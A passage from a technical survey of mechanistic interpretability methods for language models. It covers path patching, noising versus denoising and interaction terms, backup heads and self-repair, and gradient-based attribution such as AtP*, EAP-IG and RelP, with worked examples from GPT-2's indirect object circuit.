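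Despite these gaps, the 2022 circuit is still the standard test case in 2026. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released a library of thirteen circuit-finding algorithms, seven of which they had validated only on that circuit's task in GPT-2. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published head groups as its reference circuit to study whether circuits explain models' errors. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses them to check a result from other models and another task, because the heads' roles were settled before the study began. *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes eleven tasks but uses the 2022 circuit's task to test how many paraphrases of each prompt its method needs.

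The circuit is so well known that it makes a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research, since an agent that appears to discover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents (2026)* reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main stages and gives head numbers, citing published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

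### Testing a claim about many paths

Wang and colleagues changed one link at a time and looked for a large effect. In the test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a researcher instead names all the paths that matter for a behavior, replaces the input to every other path, and checks that the output stays the same.

This requires separate control of paths that share components. Suppose a model has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Its output for input x is

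f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path: through both layers, through f₁ alone, through f₀ alone, and through neither. The method treats these as four separate copies of the input. To test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output, the researcher gives the first copy a corrupted input x′ and leaves the other three clean:

f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

If the claim is right, the output should not change. The average size of the change is the unexplained effect. The proportion explained is 1 minus the unexplained effect divided by the effect of corrupting every path. A perfect explanation scores 100%, one that does no better than assuming every path is unimportant scores 0%, and a worse one has a negative score.

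The team tried this on the usual account of induction heads, in a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. One first-layer head attended to the previous token, and two second-layer heads were induction heads. Under this account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and their keys depend on the previous-token head. For this experiment, 0% meant doing no better than ignoring the paths through the two induction heads. Tested separately, the claims scored 64% for values, 49% for queries and 53% for keys, but together they scored only 28%.

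Each claim had its own score, so the team could see where paths were missing. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they also carry information about the current token. Adding those paths raised the value score to 86% and the query score to 73%, but the revised key claim reached only 56%, which suggested that the keys used more than just the preceding token. Allowing a window of three recent tokens raised the combined score from 49% to 55%.

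To find what was still missing from the explanation, the team compared the patched and original models token by token. The patched model did worse on repeated names such as "Newport", even where the preceding words gave no reason to expect a repeat. One of the induction heads seemed to copy certain words just because they had appeared before. Adding paths for this second behavior brought the explanation to 73.5%.

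A high score still shows only that the named paths are sufficient on the prompts tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that takes a majority vote among identical parts. Any majority of those parts fully explains the output, so the test will not reveal that the others also contribute. An explanation that omits the backup heads in a real circuit could pass for the same reason.

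### Isolating one complete path

In the fourth run of ordinary path patching, the changed receiver passes its new output to every later component. The score therefore combines the effects of all the paths that share the link from sender to receiver, and these effects may have opposite signs. For example, if the toy case has an added component C = ReLU(B) and the output is 3B − 2C, changing A from 0 to 2 raises both B and C to 2. Path patching from A to B then gives an effect of 2, which is the sum of 6 from the path that goes directly from B to the output and −4 from the path that continues through C.

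*IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) measures such paths separately. It computes the change in the first component's output, adds that change to the next component's clean input, and runs only that component. The difference between that component's new and clean outputs is then passed to the next one, and so on up to the logits. All other inputs keep their clean values. In the toy case, this gives 6 for the first path and −4 for the second. The calculation requires running only the components on the path, not the full model.

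GPT-2 small has far too many paths to score them all. In each layer, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and through the MLP block or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths over 12 layers, before counting token positions. Brunello and colleagues therefore search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that extending a path never increases its effect. The assumption can fail if two earlier components push the same head in opposite directions. The head's output may then be small, so the search drops the head and never reaches the two components.

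On the indirect object task, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the 2022 circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The node figure is hard to interpret without the number of nodes the method included from outside the circuit, because a search that included most of the model would also find most of the circuit. The number of these extra nodes rises steeply as the threshold falls.

The team also entered the method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits on how much of the model's performance they keep (higher is better) and how far their behavior is from the model's (lower is better).

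| Method | GPT-2 small, performance | GPT-2 small, distance | Qwen2.5, performance | Qwen2.5, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Patching single edges | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Isolated paths, removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Isolated paths, corrupted prompt | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

On GPT-2 small, the method did well when it used corrupted prompts, but no better than patching edges one at a time. On Qwen2.5, it did only a little better than random, which the team attributes to the method finding too few edges in a deeper model. The benchmark ranks edges, so the team added up the scores of all paths through each edge, which discards the information about individual paths. So these results are a poor test of whether the individual path scores are right.

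Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, object that path patching can change only one component or edge at a time. This objection applies better to the 2022 algorithm than to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version, which gives each path its own input. *Skill Path* instead splits an MLP block's response to two inputs into its response to each one alone, plus a compensation term for the remainder. The split makes paths additive, but *Skill Path* leaves the compensation terms out of the paths. If an MLP responds only when both inputs are present, its whole response goes into the compensation term and is attributed to neither path.

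### Cost and common mistakes

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. Each receiver has three inputs, so there are 28,512 possible links, and testing each link requires its own third and fourth run on every pair of prompts. Working backwards requires far fewer runs because it tests senders only for receivers already found. The four main steps of the indirect object search need about 430 tests if each group of receivers is patched together.

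Path patching still takes a lot of computation on larger models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes? (2026)* ran it on Gemma-2-2B because Llama-3.1-70B would have taken too much computation. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, first discard heads that a fast pruning method rates as unimportant and then run path patching on the rest, which reduced computation by 60% to 93%. However, this method can miss heads. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 large, ordinary path patching selected 193 heads that restored 93% of the logit difference, while the faster method found fewer than half of them and restored 68%.

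Thresholds cause problems even without pruning. In the Gemma study, the researchers first kept the heads above the "elbow", the point where the ranked effects level off. The resulting circuit performed poorly, so they added heads to each group until it reached 90% of the model's accuracy. Andersen and colleagues automate the choice by keeping heads whose effects exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations. Their rule is stricter for senders in early layers, so a cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations becomes about 1.7 in layer 11 and 2.1 in layer 1. This is meant to exclude weak links between distant components, but it also makes the search more likely to miss early indirect contributors. The search can also miss a head that affects many receivers slightly, because no single effect passes the threshold. Measuring total effects on the same prompts is a useful check, since a head that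 has a large total effect but isn't in the circuit suggests a missing link.

It is also easy to stop the search too early. The name movers attend to the right name and copy it, but their attention to Mary depends on information about which name was repeated, so the search has to continue to the source of that information. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads' output depends on where the first "John" is, although they do not attend to it directly. A search should continue for as long as a head's output contains information that is not in the tokens it attends to. Skipping an input can also end the search early. Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' keys and values because they expected to find little there, so their path patching experiments provide no evidence about senders that act through those inputs.

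Path patching can miss a link entirely if both prompts contain the same information for that link to carry. Suppose the corrupted prompt changed only the second "John" to "Paul". Mary would appear in the same place in both prompts, so a head that only carried Mary's name forward from there would score zero. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads together, using two sets of sentences. Activations from sentences in which the repeated name had a different position produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8%, so a researcher using only those sentences would have concluded that the duplicate-token and induction heads hardly matter. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) raise the related concern that researchers usually find circuits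 with one narrow prompt format, and so cannot tell whether the model uses the same components when the wording changes.

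## Contributors whose effect depends on other components

Path patching tests each link while the other heads stay at their clean values. But some components matter only when the rest of the model is in a certain state, so the same component can look essential in one experiment and irrelevant in another. A common sign is that noising and denoising give the component very different scores.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

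Suppose M is an attention head and we have a clean and a corrupted prompt. There are four possible runs:

| Run | Prompt | M's activation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean prompt |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted prompt |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean prompt |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted prompt |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define three quantities from the logit differences in these runs:

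PIE = denoised − corrupted

NIE = clean − noised

INT = NIE − PIE = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what M's clean activation adds when the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt. The natural indirect effect (NIE), in their usage, is what the model loses without that activation when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt. The interaction term (INT) is the difference between the two. PIE and NIE are both total effects in the component sense, because the change in M can reach the output by any route.

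The residual stream makes this interaction hard to avoid, because information about the prompt always bypasses M through the stream and through the other heads in M's layer. Patching M leaves this bypass unchanged. Later components apply nonlinear functions to the sum of M's output and the bypass, so the effect of changing M depends on what the bypass carries. For example, suppose the model's output is the square of this sum, and M's output and the bypass are each 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Denoising M raises the model's output from 0 to 1, while noising M lowers it from 4 to 1. PIE is therefore 1, NIE is 3 and INT is 2.

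Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in M and in the bypass between the two prompts, and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example, this gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. INT is zero if M or the bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects on the output are additive.

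A component whose output went straight to the logits would have an INT of zero if the normalization scale stayed fixed. A nonzero INT therefore suggests that later components or the normalization respond to M. An INT of zero does not rule out such a response, because an indirect effect can also be additive.

### AND and OR

Two logic gates show the extreme cases. Component A and another input, B, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. We patch only A.

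| Output | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patching one component at a time can miss a component A whose effect depends on another component B. If the output needs both A and B (the AND case), denoising A, which means restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run, has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough (the OR case), noising A, which means inserting its corrupted activation into a clean run, has no effect because B can produce the output without it.

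*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a 2024 guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, links AND gates to serial chains and OR gates to backup heads. It illustrates a chain with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the head has no effect, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects both words. Denoising therefore identifies the last stage of the chain but not the head before it.

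Denoising can detect a component early in a chain, but it can miss one whose effect also depends on another input. In the earlier toy case, where B = ReLU(A) and the output is 3B, changing A between 0 and 2 changes the output by 6 in either direction. Suppose instead that B = ReLU(A + C − 2), where C is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. Then A's PIE is 0 and its NIE is 6.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. They labeled connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as ADDER. They then tested the labels by removing connections into the same receiver. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing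 two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a receiver came almost entirely from heads with the same role, while AND connections usually came from heads with different roles. The labels are reliable only if the noising and denoising searches return similar numbers of connections. Otherwise, some ADDER connections appear in just one search and get the wrong label.

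### The indirect object circuit in both directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table lists some of these heads with their ranks, counted from the highest score.

| Head | Type | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
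| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | +0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

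Head 9.9 adds more to the score than any other head when the rest of the model is corrupted, but noising it barely lowers the score when the rest is clean. Noising head 9.6 even improves the score. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 (the size of the published circuit) under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. A search that relied on denoising with these prompts would therefore miss most of the indirect contributors that direct attribution also misses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low PIEs to the lack of a repeated name in the corrupted prompt. Another likely reason is that this prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so even if restoring an upstream head changed where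 the name movers attend, there would be neither name to copy.

PIE varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the ranking

The two rankings agree almost perfectly on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the agreement as a rank correlation across all heads:

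| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word from singular to plural or the reverse | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Starting year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
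| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | Starting year changed to end in 01 | 0.10 |

The formula for INT partly explains this pattern, since similar prompts change both the head and the bypass less. In a separate test on six heads, INT grew roughly in proportion to how far the team moved a head's activation from its clean value towards its corrupted value.

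High agreement doesn't mean that the results are complete. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads is in noising's top 26, though head 5.5 ranks second when the names are unrelated. This is probably because swapping John and Mary throughout the sentence leaves the repeated name in the same position. Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads mainly pass on that position. Their output is therefore nearly the same on both prompts, so patching it changes little and the disagreement disappears.

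Tests on artificial models can also miss the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into model weights. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero everywhere, because Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. A method's success on these models is therefore little evidence of how well it handles interactions in trained models.

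### Self-repair and backup heads

Researchers had seen OR-like behavior before anyone measured INT. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in 2022, backup heads made up for most of the loss. They suggested that this compensation came from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behavior, which they called the Hydra effect, in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers also lowered the answer's logit less than before. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

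Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair is therefore the total effect minus the direct effect, which makes it an indirect effect that opposes the direct one.

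Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the removed head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of it comes from the final normalization, which usually enlarges the remaining logits after a head is removed. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that lower the logit the head raises. When the head is removed, these neurons lower that logit less. The two negative name movers in the indirect object task act in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers' removal to these two heads.

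Most of this evidence is about heads with large direct effects. Rushing and Nanda list this as a limitation, and report only anecdotally that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. So it is less clear how often self-repair hides indirect contributors.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that it does. In this account, compensating components always oppose the component that gets removed, and removing it only takes away what they oppose. The paper studies four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. The experiments moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later unit contributed to the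 answer at each step.

The contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 68, 52 opposed the main neurons. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect object heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven were opponents. If this account is right, much self-repair resembles erasure, which also happens in the normal run. But the main evidence comes from one task and from units that the team chose because their outputs favor or suppress words related to truth. The other three heads in GPT-2 small may work differently.

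### Causes that single patches miss

Mueller counts backup heads as a case of preemption, an older problem in the philosophy of causation. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it, the second rock has no effect, though it would have broken the bottle if the first hadn't. An experimenter can find the second cause by removing the first and repeating the test.

If two causes act at once and either would have been enough, removing one alone changes nothing, so testing them separately misses both. In a neural network, this could happen if two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet confirmed such a case in a large language model. Causes there usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Mueller still argues against tolerating missed causes for the sake of a fast search, because models may store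 certain kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the results against those kinds.

Mueller mainly recommends intervening in both directions and, where possible, on sets of components. For components that mostly affect later ones, Mueller also measured a later component's activation instead of the output. A previously found circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model, had a "next item" feature with no inputs. Measuring effects on that feature's activation revealed earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. It also revealed features for citation formats, which probably reflect the test data more than the behavior.

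### Ablating groups

Scores for single components don't predict the effect of ablating several at once, which means replacing the activations of all of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a group is the sum of the members' NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, but ablating the whole group measures their combined contribution directly.

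In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This happened because the other 118 heads change from helpful to harmful once the circuit is ablated. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

For two components, the cross-interaction is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. Its sign is the opposite of INT's, so it is −1 for the AND gate and +1 for the OR gate. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions, as one would expect in a chain. MLP blocks can overlap. In the greater-than task, for example, ablating the layer 1 block lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 block lowered it by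 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also found that S-inhibition and induction heads depend on each other, and that duplicate-token and induction heads can partly replace each other. Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 had almost no effect alone but mattered in pairs. Yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank head 4.11 seventh by NIE. One study replaced activations with averages and the other with activations from a matching corrupted prompt, which may explain the different results for head 4.11.

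To find backups without testing every pair, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove a known group of components and measure how much each remaining component's ablation effect grows. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ranking the other 141 heads by growth separated the eight published backups from the rest with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score from measurements on the intact model was 0.665. When the team removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

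The method is less well supported outside this circuit. Across 12 further tests, growth agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a known group to start from.

The published backups vary in how they respond to the name movers' ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative INT but hardly matter more afterwards. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, yet its NIE grows from 0.05 to 0.31. The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures, since a head's direct contribution can grow without its total effect growing as much. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after the name movers' removal, and Gong and colleagues found that the group's direct contribution nearly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68.

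### Should researchers remove the interaction?

Denoising gives PIE, which excludes INT. Ranking components by PIE recovers the ones missed before, but it misses the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads instead. Choosing nearly identical prompts also shrinks INT, but hides the induction heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend keeping INT and using it as a diagnostic. A negative INT suggests other components can make up for the loss of the one being measured, while a positive INT with a PIE near zero suggests the component depends on others being active. However, the sign alone does not identify the relationship. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the induction heads less useful and halves the harm that the negative name movers do.

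INT also describes a head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't identify which components the head interacts with. The team could interpret the values in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating groups. In a model where each function is spread over many components, one INT value could mix several relationships. The team says that only a full search over combinations can guarantee control of the interactions, and such a search is impractical for current models.

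### A practical procedure

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Noise and denoise every component on the same pairs of prompts, using the same metric. All components share the clean and corrupted runs, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small need 290 runs per pair.
2. Repeat this with a different kind of corrupted prompt, such as unrelated names as well as swapped ones.
3. Rank the components by NIE and by PIE. List those whose ranks differ widely, and check how much their scores vary between prompts.
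4. If a component has a high NIE and a PIE near zero, use path patching to find likely partners and ablate it together with them. If the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, they probably belong to the same chain.
5. If a component has a high PIE and a low NIE, ablate it together with components that have a similar role. A joint effect larger than the sum suggests that they can replace one another.
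6. Ablate the main group found so far and measure every remaining component again. This can find backups like head 10.2, whose small INT would not stand out in step 3.
7. Ablate the main group once more while holding the suspected backups at their outputs from the normal run. If the logit difference falls further, their response was repairing some of the damage. In Gong and colleagues' test, holding the eight published backups fixed in this way cost another 0.57.

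## Estimating every connection with gradients

Patching needs a separate run for each component or link, so it becomes too slow as their number grows. GPT-2 small has 32,491 links when the graph includes attention heads, MLP blocks, token embeddings and logits (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Patching individual neurons can take far more runs. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Gradients can estimate all these effects at once, but the estimates fail most often for components that act through later attention or through several competing routes.

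### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats each patch as a small change and assumes that the model responds to it in a straight line. For noising, the estimated effect is

(a_corrupted − a_clean) · g

Here a is the component's activation, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in that activation. The gradient comes from the clean run. For denoising, it comes from the corrupted run, and the two activations swap places.

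In the toy case, B = ReLU(A) and the output is 3B. B changes by 1 for each unit of A, and the output changes by 3 for each unit of B, so the gradient for A is 1 × 3 = 3. If A is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the estimate is (0 − 2) × 3 = −6, which is exact. A gets this score even though it affects the output only through B.

A backward pass does this calculation for the whole model, working back from the logit difference through the layers until every activation has a gradient. In the store prompt, it goes back through the name movers' queries to the S-inhibition heads, then through those heads' values to the duplicate-token heads at the second "John". Attribution patching therefore estimates total effects, whereas direct logit attribution estimates only direct ones. It needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000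 times faster than patching each one separately for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The same three passes also give a score for the link from a sender u to a receiver v:

(u_corrupted − u_clean) · g_v

Here u is the sender's output and g_v is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. Each factor depends on only one end of the link, so scoring another link takes one more dot product and no more model runs. As in path patching, the score includes all later effects of the receiver's response.

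A sender's link scores add up to its attribution score. Its link to the logits estimates its direct effect, and its other links together estimate its indirect effect, so the method can list likely indirect contributors and the receivers they act through. The dot products take time in larger models. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters, the dot products take more compute than the passes, even if each MLP block counts as a single unit.

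### Saturated attention

A straight-line estimate fails when the clean run is on a flat part of a curve and the patch would move it off that part. Attention weights are often on a flat part because the softmax flattens near 0 and 1.

Suppose a name mover divides its attention between Mary and John. On the clean prompt, Mary's attention score is 6 higher than John's, which gives Mary a weight of 0.9975. The corrupted query makes Mary's score 6 lower than John's, so Mary's weight falls to 0.0025. The actual change in weight is −0.995. But the slope at the clean point is only about 0.0025, and the score difference changes by −12, so the estimated change in weight is −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03.

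This error affects every component that acts through the query, including the S-inhibition heads, because their gradients contain the same tiny slope. The name mover's own output gets an accurate score, since no softmax lies between it and the logits. Attribution patching can therefore rank direct contributors too high relative to indirect ones, even though it estimates total effects.

Kramár and colleagues compared components' estimated and true ranks in Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot when patched. Their improved method, AtP*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate how the change in those weights affects the output. In the example, it would use the real change of −0.995. Doing this for all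 queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, and it removed most of the serious misses on the Barcelona prompt.

However, this corrects only the scores of the queries and keys. The score for an S-inhibition head's output still uses a gradient that passes through the softmax, so the head can score low even when the query it changes ranks high. Kramár and colleagues also describe a version for links, which recomputes the softmax for each link into a query or key. That version is better for finding the heads that control another head's attention.

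### Effects that cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose noising a component lowers the logit difference by 10 directly but raises it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of −1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

AtP* handles this with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If the model in the example has 24 layers and the indirect effect runs only through layer 8, the estimates are:

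| Layer dropped | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attribution patching) | −10 | +9.9 | −0.1 |
| Layer 8 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| The component's own layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the other 22 layers | −10 | +9.9 | −0.1 |

GradDrop adds up the absolute values of the 24 estimates and divides by 23, since dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. The result is (10 + 22 × 0.1) / 23 = 0.53. This is about half the true size, but it is five times the ordinary estimate and may be enough to put the component on a list for patching.

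Two indirect effects can cancel in the same way. Of the three worst-missed neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop can separate such routes only if they run through different layers. If two heads in the same layer cancel each other's effects, dropping that layer removes both effects.

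Effects can also cancel across prompts, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging. They found GradDrop less useful on sets of prompts than on single pairs, because routes that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which keeps the formula for links but changes how the gradient is computed. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs a backward pass on each blend, and averages the gradients, rather than using the gradient from the clean prompt alone.

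Suppose A is the input in the toy case, with a value of −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one. Noising A raises the output from 0 to 6. The ReLU is flat at −1, so ordinary attribution patching estimates an effect of 0. Between −1 and 2, the gradient is 0 for a third of the way and 3 for the rest, which averages to 2. Multiplying this average by the change of 3 in A gives 6, the right answer. EAP-IG usually uses five steps, which would give 5.4 here.

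The blending also lets us use KL divergence as the metric. Ordinary attribution patching can't use it, because the divergence between the model's clean output and itself is zero, and so is its gradient.

But blending the whole prompt changes every component at once, whereas a patch changes only one. In the earlier AND gate, written as A × B, noising A has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0, but the averaged gradient is 0.5. So if a component matters only together with others, its EAP-IG score can fall between the noising and denoising results.

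Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits from the highest-scoring links, replaced the activations on all other links with corrupted ones, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They call this "faithfulness", although it shows only that a circuit's outputs are similar to the model's, and the circuit could produce them by different steps. EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as those from ordinary attribution patching. Circuits built from actual patching scores sometimes did better than both, so approximating the scores can produce a worse circuit. They also found that a circuit can share many components with a published one and yet preserve the behavior poorly.

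### Changing the backward pass itself

*RelP*, short for relevance patching (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the two forward passes and single backward pass but replaces some of the gradients in the backward pass. The replacements come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The backward pass treats the normalization scale as a constant. In MLP blocks that multiply two signals, it halves the gradient to avoid counting the same output twice.

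The third change concerns smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU. RelP replaces the function's slope with its output divided by its input. At an input of −0.75, the slope of GELU is almost zero, while this ratio is 0.23. If a patch moves the input to 0, the output rises by 0.17. RelP estimates this rise exactly, while the ordinary gradient estimates almost no change. But if the patch moves the input to −1.5, the output rises by 0.07 and RelP predicts a fall of 0.17. The rule is accurate when the patched input is near zero, but elsewhere its estimate can have the wrong sign.

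In practice, it helped a lot with MLP blocks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts with the names swapped. The table gives each method's correlation with the patching results for five of their eight models.

| Model | Attention, ordinary | Attention, RelP | MLP, ordinary | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
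| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Ordinary attribution patching is especially inaccurate for the first MLP block in GPT-2 small. This block mostly acts as an extension of the token embedding, so many later components depend on it, and a search for indirect contributors should find it. RelP's estimate is much closer to the block's true effect.

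The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker, so the high correlations in small models may not carry over to large ones. Swapped names are also an easy test, since noising and denoising give nearly the same results on them in GPT-2 small.

Relevance propagation also has an optional rule that treats attention weights as constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it out. With this rule, no gradient can pass through a query or key, so a head that acts only by redirecting later attention gets a score of zero. Without it, saturated attention is still a problem for the gradient. Whether RelP can find heads like the S-inhibition heads therefore depends partly on whether the version used includes this rule.

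### Tracing credit without gradients

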